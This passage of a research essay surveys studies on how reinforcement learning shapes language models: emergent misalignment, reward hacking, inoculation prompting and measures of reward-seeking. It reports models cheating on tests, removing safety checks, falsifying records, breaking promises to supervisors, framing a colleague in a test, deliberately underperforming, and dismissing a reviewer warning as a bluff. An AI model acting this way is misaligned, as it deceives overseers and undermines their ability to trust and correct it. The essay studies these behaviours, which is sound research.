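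Some tools are biased the other way, towards finding something new. Shportko's crosscoder is designed to create features exclusive to one model, and Park's method can count an attention head as new because the text has changed. Park and colleagues also cite Ma and colleagues (2026), who warn that many supposed "reasoning features" may only track words and phrases common in reasoning.

The objection is weaker against comparisons that use the same tool on different kinds of training. Shi and colleagues found far fewer new features after reinforcement than after SFT. For the objection to explain this, the new features from reinforcement would have to be harder to detect. That is possible, since SFT trains a model to copy written solutions while reinforcement rewards only results, but it is an additional assumption.

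Venhoff's test also depends less on whether people can interpret what they find, because it measures scores. Anything that steering fails to reproduce shows up in the remaining gap. For the 7B and 32B reinforcement-trained models, about half the gap remained on competition problems, which leaves considerable room for new computation beyond the rule for when to take each step.

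## Does cheating learned under reinforcement spread into wider misbehaviour?

Most of the evidence so far concerns skills rather than motives. Researchers can look for a change in motives by letting a model learn to cheat. If a model that earns rewards by cheating on programming tests also becomes more likely to deceive users or undermine its overseers, reinforcement has changed something more general than how it writes code. Even then, the bad character could be new or one the model had learned to portray in pretraining.

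### Rewards for bad advice

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code (Betley and colleagues, 2025). In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, whereas the original model's list began with freelance work.

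Both of these experiments used SFT, so the models had bad answers to copy. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on a score alone can also cause wider misbehaviour. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. As training went on, the models more often gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They also became less coherent, so the researchers measured the last version of each model with less than 5% incoherent answers.

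Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have drawn on a representation of misalignment that the model already had, because scores carry so little information. Scores can't describe an entire malicious outlook, so the model must have learned most of it earlier.

The starting model also made more difference under reinforcement than under SFT. OpenAI had trained one version of o3-mini without safety data, and this version became much more misaligned than the ordinary one. In similar SFT experiments with GPT-4o, safety training made no meaningful difference. This is probably because a model that rarely writes anything malicious gives the grader few malicious answers to reward.

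In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often referred to itself as ChatGPT. Models rewarded for giving wrong advice sometimes took on another identity in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", and did so on many more prompts than models rewarded for giving correct advice.

In these experiments the grader was designed to reward bad answers, so the models weren't exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Wang and colleagues also examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned, during reinforcement learning, to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it was more likely than a model trained with a stricter grader to state answers it had no means of finding and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. These behaviours may be early signs of a worse character. They could also be the same cheating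 habit applied to other tasks, since in each case the model appears to succeed by skipping something it should have done.

### The toxic persona feature

The best-known evidence about what emergent misalignment looks like inside a network comes from GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning, not from the reinforcement experiments with o3-mini. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice.

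The feature that controlled misbehaviour most strongly is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers.

However, each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of misbehaviours, and none of the mixtures matched the effect of a single feature. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering it towards a sarcasm feature did produce errors.

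OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activity fell most after the same fine-tuning. One of them is normally most active at the start of an assistant's reply. Turning it back up reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model. Further training also reduces misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that insecure code had made misaligned on 120 examples of secure code, and only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Even fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

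If a few dozen updates can bring back the helpful Assistant, the earlier training probably didn't destroy it. This fits the idea that training selects among characters. But if SFT had created a new kind of character, an autoencoder trained on pretraining text could not have revealed it.

### Open models that learned to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic found that models which learned reward hacking in its production training environments became broadly misaligned, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The three researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, couldn't examine Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments, so they repeated the experiment with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, all of which have public weights.

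They trained these models on programming problems with three deliberate flaws in the scoring. The starting models never cheated without being told how, so the researchers put hints in the prompt or first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, describing the flaws. Some runs accidentally used both methods.

After reinforcement, they ran six tests of misbehaviour and averaged the results. One test puts the model to work at a trading firm, where it can expand its own role by framing a human colleague. The ranges below cover the runs that Golechha and colleagues report in detail:

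| Source of knowledge about the flaws | Models that learned to cheat | Misaligned answers, average of six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | all four, in most runs | 4.0% to 6.4% | 4% to 27% |
| Documents | both Olmo models | 5.7% to 12.8% | 15% to 65% |
| Hints and documents | all four | 2.3% to 14.8% | 0% to 71% |

The averages depend heavily on the test about framing a colleague. In the run with an average of 12.8%, the model framed its colleague 65% of the time but averaged 2.4% on the other five tests. A model that had become generally malicious should have misbehaved more on all of them.

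Comparisons with models trained on the same problems without the flaws also gave mixed results. After training with the documents, the larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The result for the smaller Olmo model is less certain because its comparison model had also drifted towards misbehaviour. With both hints and documents, the larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

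Olmo may be hard to corrupt. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Olmo model on insecure code, the method that first produced emergent misalignment, its average misalignment rose by only about four percentage points. Reinforcement learning on flawed problems had a similar-sized effect.

Some of the misbehaviour may not come from reinforcement. Fine-tuning on documents about hacking made the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic had reported no such increase in its own model.

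### Cheating that stayed narrower

In 2026, another group of researchers used reinforcement alone, without hints or documents. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on a wide range of programming tasks with flaws that the models had to find. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both also cheated more on some tasks quite unlike those in training.

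But they didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers gave them the six tests that Anthropic had used, which were also the starting point for the Institute's tests, and found almost no misbehaviour except on one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they did after SFT on insecure code.

The set-ups differ in several ways that could explain this. The Institute's models could succeed with a few tricks that worked on every problem, whereas many of the tricks in the later experiment depended on the task. Repeating one trick might lead a model to portray a cheat in general, while needing many might only teach it when each one works. The researchers acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. They say they may also have trained for too short a time or on too few kinds of task.

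Another possible explanation is that the hints and documents were missing. Both could lead a model to see many separate tricks as "reward hacking" and connect them with whatever else it associates with the term. But the documents can't be essential, because some of the Institute's runs with only hints also produced misbehaviour.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. GPT-OSS-120B is the only model in both, and its misbehaviour hardly increased in the Institute's runs with hints either. The Institute's clearest results came from Olmo models, which the later study didn't use. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports similarly limited spread in a much larger Anthropic model, which took seriously harmful actions in pursuit of reward but behaved well in tests without a clear grader.

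The reinforcement-only experiment also included an attempt to provoke emergent misalignment. Partway through training, the model began to receive warnings that cheating was completely unacceptable. It cheated less for a while and then returned to its old rate, but it still didn't misbehave elsewhere. This result is hard to reconcile with the persona selection model, because cheating in defiance of such a warning should be strong evidence of a bad character. However, the language model was already in the habit of cheating when the warnings began and never mentioned them in its reasoning, so it may have learned to ignore them rather than defy them.

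### Does it matter what the model has read about cheating?

*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* uses the persona selection model to explain why cheating might spread. Pretraining text contains good and evil AI characters, and the model can be fairly likely to adopt either. A third possible character is a good AI that cheats on tests. Rewarding cheating favours both the evil AI and the good AI that cheats, so which of them the model adopts depends on how likely each was to begin with.

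Suppose the model initially gives a 94% probability to an honest Assistant, 5% to a malicious one, and 1% to a well-meaning one that games tests. The honest Assistant cheats on one problem in 1,000, and the other two cheat on half. Under the formula from Marks and colleagues, rewarding one instance of cheating raises the probability of the malicious Assistant to 81% and that of the well-meaning test-gamer to 16%. If earlier training had made the well-meaning test-gamer ten times as likely, at the honest Assistant's expense, the probability of the malicious Assistant would rise to only 33%. The proposal is therefore to add training documents about well-meaning AI systems that game their tests.

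Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested a version of this idea on Llama-3.3-70B. They first applied reinforcement without the documents, using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and giving the model hints about how to cheat. Misbehaviour rose as the model began to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Each run normally lasted only 24 updates. So little training seems unlikely to build a malicious character from nothing, so this is good evidence that reinforcement can draw out a character the model could already portray.

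They then fine-tuned the same model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The fine-tuning seemed to work, because the model described hacking positively, maintained that position in debates, and rated its own cheating more favourably. But when it learned to cheat under reinforcement, it became more misaligned than the model that hadn't been trained on the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

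This is the opposite of what the calculation predicts. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment that the model had learned in pretraining. That seems plausible, since a text that defends cheating often has to mention what people dislike about it. One of the documents opens with a well-known case of an AI system that pursued points instead of its task. The documents also contained very little text compared with the pretraining data.

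Another experiment created a link that the model didn't already have, between reward hacking and consequentialism (judging acts by their results). It used about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who favour consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Reinforcement for cheating made a model trained on these documents markedly more consequentialist. Neither the reinforcement nor the documents had this effect alone.

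The experiment rewarded the model only for code, but this changed its answers about ethics in a direction the researchers had chosen beforehand. The persona selection model predicts this, because the documents determine what sort of character the model associates with cheating. A shard theorist could say that the documents linked two ideas in the network, so strengthening one also strengthened the other. That is consistent with Turner's point that networks update more easily in ways that build on what they already have, but shard theory wouldn't have predicted this particular result. On either account, the effect of reinforcement spread from code to ethics through a connection the model had learned from text.

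### Inoculation prompting

Developers may be able to limit the spread through inoculation prompting, which changes what a rewarded act implies. During training, they add an instruction that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when the model goes into use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this with SFT in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals.

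The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and other narrow data, with an added line describing the assistant as malicious. When tested without that line, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained without it, though they still wrote insecure code.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the training answers less surprising. Training that raises a token's log-probability pushes up the token's score in the network's last step in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. On their account, training then does little to change the model's general behaviour.

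On the persona reading, the instruction makes cheating weaker evidence of a malicious character, because an honest Assistant with permission to cheat may cheat as often as a malicious one. In the three-character example, if all three cheat half the time under the instruction, a rewarded cheat leaves their probabilities unchanged at 94%, 5% and 1%.

Shard theory suggests a different explanation. The instruction activates a tendency to do as the prompt asks, and the rewards strengthen that tendency. Once the instruction is gone, nothing activates the cheating. This would also explain why an inoculated model can still become broadly misaligned if a prompt at test time describes it as writing insecure code, a result that Tan and colleagues find puzzling. On this view, training has tied the bad behaviour to certain contexts instead of preventing the model from learning it.

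Tan and colleagues tried an instruction that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the bad behaviour. It had no protective effect, so a distinctive context isn't enough by itself. In a further experiment, an instruction worked only after the researchers had taught the model a fact it needed to understand what the instruction implied. The meaning of the prompt matters, as the persona reading predicts. A shard theorist can reply that only a relevant instruction activates the tendency to comply, so the rewards strengthen compliance instead of a general readiness to cheat.

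Results under reinforcement are less consistent. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated but scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit in the smaller Olmo model, and some of its highest rates of misbehaviour came from runs with inoculation prompts.

Two other studies measured whether the cheating itself continued. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time during training, and almost never once the researchers removed the instruction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a weaker effect. Its models still cheated 23% to 45% of the time on average, depending on the test conditions. A stronger KL penalty reduced cheating there too, but mostly by stopping the model from learning anything useful. A more selective penalty worked better.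 It let the model change under the training prompt but kept its answers under the ordinary prompt close to the original model's.

### Honest answers, suspicious reasoning

A model can also learn to cheat from examples that contain no cheating. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. To pass every test, a program had to treat the incorrect one as a special case. An instruction encouraged the model to do this, and 28% of its answers cheated. All the cheating answers were then discarded, many of the rest were checked by hand, and the model was fine-tuned on 146 honest ones.

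The model cheated less after training on examples that kept the original instruction. When the researchers left the instruction out, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it had learned from was honest.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. This reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in about a third, and noted that one of them was wrong in a fifth. The model thus learned to think about the tests unprompted. Some of its later reasoning presumably led to cheating, because nothing filtered cheats out of its new answers.

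This experiment used SFT on filtered answers, but reinforcement could have a similar effect. If thoughts about cheating appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, GRPO will make them more common, even if the grader detects all cheating.

The effect also depends on the starting model. The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more but reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In a comment on the study, one reader suggests that a model changes most where the examples differ from what it predicts. The reasoning about cheating would then have more effect on a model that seldom produces such reasoning, while the honest ending would have more effect on a model that often cheats. But every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

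Turner, who suggested the experiment, thinks the result supports the view of reward behind shard theory. The researchers selected honest answers, but training also strengthened the thoughts that led to them, including thoughts about cheating. Another commenter agrees that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more common, but notes that it does not necessarily strengthen the hidden computation that produced the reasoning. Turner accepted a similar point in 2022.

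The persona selection model can explain the result without referring to hidden computation. Someone who keeps thinking about how to satisfy tests that nobody has mentioned probably cares a lot about passing. Honest answers that contain such thoughts are therefore evidence for that kind of character, who will sometimes cheat.

A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reports that changing the prompt in the opposite direction reduces misbehaviour, with the prompts used to sample answers encouraging misbehaviour less than the prompts used to update the weights. Both accounts can also explain this result. Under the persona reading, good behaviour is stronger evidence about a character when the prompt offered an excuse for behaving worse. A shard theorist would expect the model to sample better reasoning, which training then strengthens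 even in situations that invite cheating.

The two readings differ on what else training should change. If the model has adopted the character of someone preoccupied with passing tests, it should also show that preoccupation outside programming, such as when advising a student about exams. If training has only strengthened a habit of checking the tests, that habit should appear mainly in tasks that have tests to check. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* measured cheating only on programming problems, so its results fit both readings.

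## Does reinforcement produce reward-seeking that no pretrained character explains?

A model that keeps reasoning about tests may only have a habit of checking them, or it may be reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model chooses actions because they are likely to score well, even when they depart from the task. Reinforcement might create this motive from nothing, or strengthen one that a character in the pretraining text already had.

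### Gaming a task and wanting the reward

People have asked Turner whether models' frequent cheating on tests shows that *Reward is not the optimization target* was wrong. He replies that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model produces high-scoring outputs in an unintended way, for example by writing a program that stores the expected test answers instead of computing them. In reward optimisation, a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it. Turner thinks nearly all the cheating seen so far is specification gaming, whereas his essay was about reward optimisation.

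Some cases are hard to classify, such as one critic's example of a model that had to make a function run faster and instead changed the timer to report zero. The timer could count as part of the task or part of the reward calculation. Another critic doubts that the distinction matters much once a model is in use, because there is usually no reward signal to overwrite. A model that does whatever would have scored well could cause much the same trouble whether or not it seeks the reward itself.

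Turner relies on *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about the model Anthropic tested, but AI companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) later gave models much easier access to their rewards by training them on grades they gave themselves. Their rewards soon reached about 0.95, while their accuracy stayed at about 0.05. This apparent reward optimisation didn't require any general wish for reward, because training directly reinforced giving high grades.

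Turner has said that he would be proved wrong by a published result in which a model, across varied tasks, chooses getting a higher reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time when it can't do both. The model would have to act on the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. The behaviour would also have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that encourage it.

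A second prediction concerns the cause of the behaviour. To disprove it, researchers would also have to find the behaviour in a model whose pretraining text never mentioned AI, show that it persists after they remove the stereotype of the badly behaved AI, or credibly trace it to reinforcement alone.

### Can policy gradients train a planner?

One objection to Turner's essay is that policy-gradient methods can produce a network that plans for reward. Suppose a network with no memory repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and the left button always gives reward during training. The network learns to press left and keeps doing so after training ends, even if the reward moves to the right button.

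Now suppose the network can see its past choices and rewards, and the two buttons often swap reward rates during training. The network learns to change buttons after a run of failures, and it keeps doing so after its weights stop changing. Suppose the better button gives a reward 80% of the time, the other does so 20% of the time, and there is a 2% chance that they have just swapped. A failure on the button that was better is four times as likely if they have. Two failures in a row raise the probability of a swap to about 25%, and three raise it to about 57%, so a well-trained network should change buttons after the third. Each update only made rewarded actions more likely, yet the trained network behaves as if it works out which action will be rewarded.

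Language models can read their own earlier attempts and any test results, and developers train them on many tasks with different graders, so a general method for working out what a grader rewards would be useful. The objection that policy-gradient training can produce reward-seeking seems right. But the buttons can't show whether it does so in practice, because pressing them has no purpose apart from the payout, and the network never has to choose between a task and a reward.

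### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*) fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe only these preferences, not how AI models respond to them, so the models have no behaviour to imitate.

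The researchers first tried changing one party's preference at a time, but this didn't work. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Giving two parties directly conflicting preferences avoids the problem.

Let R₁ be the share of answers with a certain feature when the grader prefers it and users don't, and R₂ the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure is

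gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Comparing odds instead of percentages keeps the measure useful for features that are very common or very rare.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader.

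They then tested four versions of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, saved during reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over an invented EU law. Its preferences among those three changed much less, so the shift was probably not just a growing readiness to follow whatever the documents described. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

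Højmark and colleagues also measured honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish its task only by using it. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

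Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did with this belief, so the more striking result is that it rarely did so once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

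The gap also grew in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement to cheat on programming tests. On one feature, the average difference between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. In the earlier experiment with reinforcement alone, both models learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned, so reinforcement can apparently make a model attend more to its grader without giving it a generally malicious character.

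The o3 results come from a single run, and the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked. Even the earliest version of the model had been through some reinforcement, so the study doesn't show how the base model would have behaved. The results also don't meet Turner's criteria, because a model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task has still finished it and hasn't tampered with the reward.

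A simpler test on the same run comes closer. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the model is asked for one kind of number, such as an odd one, while a stray piece of data suggests that a grader rewards the other kind. The late version of the model followed this hint more often than the early one. It also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not "cost" or "loss". It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt included a statement that this was misaligned, or a warning that a person would review its reasoning. In one case, it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

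Here the model chooses an expected reward over the task, as in Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer. But it does so through its answer, without interfering with the grader, so the test doesn't meet his stricter criteria. The test also can't show whether the model valued reward for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

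### Thinking about the grader without a villain

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined o3's written reasoning during the same run. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or monitoring that isn't part of a task's story, as when a player chooses a character's move using knowledge the character lacks. Metagaming became more common in tests of both capabilities and alignment. The alignment tests were not part of the model's training, but the share of cases in which it remarked that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Newer OpenAI models have shown a similar rise in metagaming.

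Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it.

Late in the run, the model falsified the records in that test 95% of the time. Yet Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case where it adopted a bad persona, like the "bad boy" in o3-mini's reasoning. It also gave no misaligned answers on two of the tests Anthropic used to find broad misbehaviour in models that cheat.

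One reason may be that the model often convinced itself that its developers wanted the bad action, for example to test whether it was cunning enough. If so, the persona selection model can explain the absence of a villainous persona in the same way it explains inoculation prompting, since misbehaviour that seems permitted is weak evidence of a bad character.

A model could work out what its grader rewards and still follow other values, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 experiments, points out. Outside these controlled tests, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents involved in a July security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored.

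Safety training had mixed effects on o3's metagaming. Between the end of the capabilities run and release, metagaming fell from 55% to 3% of cases in the test about falsified records, and the model almost stopped falsifying them. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62% to 58%. In a test where a high score would prevent the model's release, it rose from 24% to 55%, and the model deliberately underperformed more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the fall to 3% reflects better motives or reasoning that the model no longer writes down.

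### Preferences in the user's lines

Marks and colleagues used a coin-flip test to look for motives in text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Unlike its base model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcomes that suit the Assistant. The full test had 50 versions, which combined five tasks Claude prefers with five it avoids and swapped heads and tails, so a bias towards the word "heads" can't explain the result.

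The result is hard to interpret because very different accounts predict it. The network may have acquired preferences, traits may have leaked from the Assistant, or the network may have learned to predict events that turn out as the Assistant would like, as in a story whose author favours the hero.

Other examples are inconclusive. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to continue a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, it always changes the subject, even though nothing marks the text as a conversation. But when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file. If an agent with its own goals were behind the Assistant, we might expect to see signs of it in such cases, but Marks and colleagues usually see none.

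The test also compares a base model with one that has been through all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement. It measures a preference for harmless tasks rather than for high scores. A more relevant version would let the coin decide between a task the model can pass and one whose test is impossible to pass. Researchers could run it on the base model and on versions saved throughout reinforcement.

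### A drive, a stereotype or a router

Reinforcement may have built a drive towards whatever the grader rewards. Most of what a model learns helps with only some tasks, but working out what the grader rewards helps with nearly all of them, so reinforcement should keep strengthening it. The growing gap in o3 fits this explanation. So does an Anthropic finding, cited by Højmark and colleagues, that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that are hard to exploit, and that the difference grows during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward. That representation evidently helps the model earn rewards, but it could have begun as a concept from pretraining.

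Turner suspects that the motive may also come from the stereotype of the reward-seeking AI in pretraining text. A model that learns it is a clever AI might behave like that stereotype. Marks and colleagues show that such stereotypes are easy to bring out. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a mention of its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They think it extremely unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this answer. Tice and colleagues also found in experiments that text about AI in pretraining affects how a model later behaves.

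This explanation is consistent with the growth of reward-seeking during reinforcement, because rewards can make an existing character more likely. The model's apparent lack of malice is harder to explain, since the AI in these stories would probably be deceitful and want power as well as reward. An ordinary student might fit better. Pretraining text must contain many students who want good marks and try to guess what the examiner is looking for, and a model that portrayed one would think about graders constantly without seeming malicious.

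Marks and colleagues' "router" view could explain reward-seeking even if no character seeks reward. Post-training may add a simple mechanism that chooses which persona the model portrays. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, for example, it might try different personas until one held the user's attention, even though none of them had that aim. Similarly, a router could select an honest persona when honesty is rewarded and a ruthless one when finishing the task is rewarded. Marks and colleagues add that such a mechanism may work differently in unfamiliar situations.

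A router alone doesn't explain o3's written reasoning very well. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version wrote that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and that it would break its promise. The character in that text is thinking about the grader. A router might have selected such a character, but then the reward-seeking would belong partly to the character.

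### Experiments that could separate them

Researchers could pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without any mention of AI, then give both the same reinforcement. If reward-seeking grew only in the first model, the stereotype of reward-seeking AI would be the likely source. If it grew in both, the stereotype would be unnecessary, though the second model could still have learned the behaviour from text about students and examiners. Removing that text as well might leave a model that didn't understand what a test was.

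The usual measure would spoil this experiment because the documents Højmark and colleagues use are about AI graders, and the second model would learn from them what the researchers had kept from it. Documents about human examiners might work instead. Another difficulty is that Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI for models with only 6.9 billion parameters, which may not reason about graders well enough to become reward-seeking.

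To test for a router, researchers could hold a model's persona fixed, perhaps by steering it along the Assistant axis, and then change its beliefs about the grader. They could repeat the test while the model portrays someone who doesn't care about scores. The explanations predict different results:

| Source of reward-seeking | Persona fixed as the Assistant | Persona fixed as someone indifferent to scores |
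|---|---|---|
| A drive in the network | still follows the grader | still follows the grader |
| The Assistant's character | still follows the grader | stops following the grader |
| A router | stops following the grader | stops following the grader |

Steering may not hold a persona completely fixed, so a router could still have some effect. The coin-flip result also suggests that the Assistant's traits might leak into the other characters a model portrays. If they do, a reward-seeking Assistant would be hard to distinguish from a drive in the network.

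## Does the answer change when reinforcement is scaled up?

Most of the experiments on skills used fairly small models and short training runs. Leading developers train much larger models and can run far more reinforcement learning, so a limit found in a university experiment might not apply to their models.

Reinforcement can build competence without any pretraining to draw on. Marks and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program (Silver and colleagues, 2017) that started with random weights and learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human without seeing a human game. But AlphaZero had several advantages that a language model lacks.

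### What chess provides and language doesn't

AlphaZero's network took in a position, suggested moves and estimated who would win. During training, a search program used those suggestions to look ahead from each position. The network then learned to suggest the moves the search selected and to predict how the game would end. Even random play sometimes ends in checkmate, so the earliest games included some wins to learn from. Because AlphaZero played against itself, its opponent was always as strong as it was, and winning never became hopeless or automatic as it improved.

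A language model with random weights would have no successes to learn from. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, while a language model may choose each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Suppose a trillion different 20-token answers to a question would all pass the check. A random network would write one of them about once in 10⁸⁸ attempts, so every sample in every GRPO group would fail and the model would learn nothing. Pretraining solves this by producing a starting model that already succeeds some of the time.

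That strong start also makes the results harder to interpret. AlphaZero's skill can only have come from reinforcement and the search program, whereas a language model's skill may come from either stage of training. Like chess, mathematics and programming have fixed rules and results that a computer can check. But they have no opponent that improves at the same rate as the model, so developers must supply problems of the right difficulty, as in the curriculum experiments.

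### How much can a reward teach?

One argument for expecting little from reinforcement concerns information. If a model passes a check with probability p, learning the result of one attempt gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when p is a half, and less for any other value. The attempt may be thousands of tokens long. In pretraining, by contrast, every token tells the network something.

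To compare the two, we need a typical figure for pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the standard measure, log-perplexity. One takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-4's log-perplexity at about 0.91 on its main test set. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts this to about 1.3 bits per token. For 10,000 tokens, the comparison is then:

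| What the model trains on | Information received |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text, at GPT-4's rate | 13,000 bits |
| One attempt, 50% chance of success | 1 bit |
| One attempt, 10% chance | 0.47 bits |
| One attempt, 1% chance | 0.08 bits |
| One attempt, 1 in 10,000 chance | 0.0015 bits |

By this measure, reinforcement would have to account for more than 99.99% of all training tokens to supply as much information as pretraining, even if every problem had the ideal difficulty.

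In some ways, the comparison understates how much a model can learn from reinforcement. Most of those 13,000 bits concern incidental details, such as a variable's name, while a reward concerns only whether the answer worked, which is what the developer wants to improve. Rewards from 100 million attempts can also add up to as many as 100 million bits, far more than the 208 bits that fit into the 13-number update by Morris and colleagues.

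Reinforcement should be much better at teaching broadly useful habits than specialised ones, because rewards add up faster for skills that many tasks share. Suppose that checking one's work raises the success rate from 50% to 51%. Eight attempts at one problem are too few to reveal this benefit, because chance makes a much bigger difference. With 20,000 attempts that include checking and 20,000 that don't, the benefit would be about twice the typical chance difference. Eight attempts at each of 5,000 problems would supply that many. If checking helped on only one problem in a thousand, only 40 of those attempts would be relevant.

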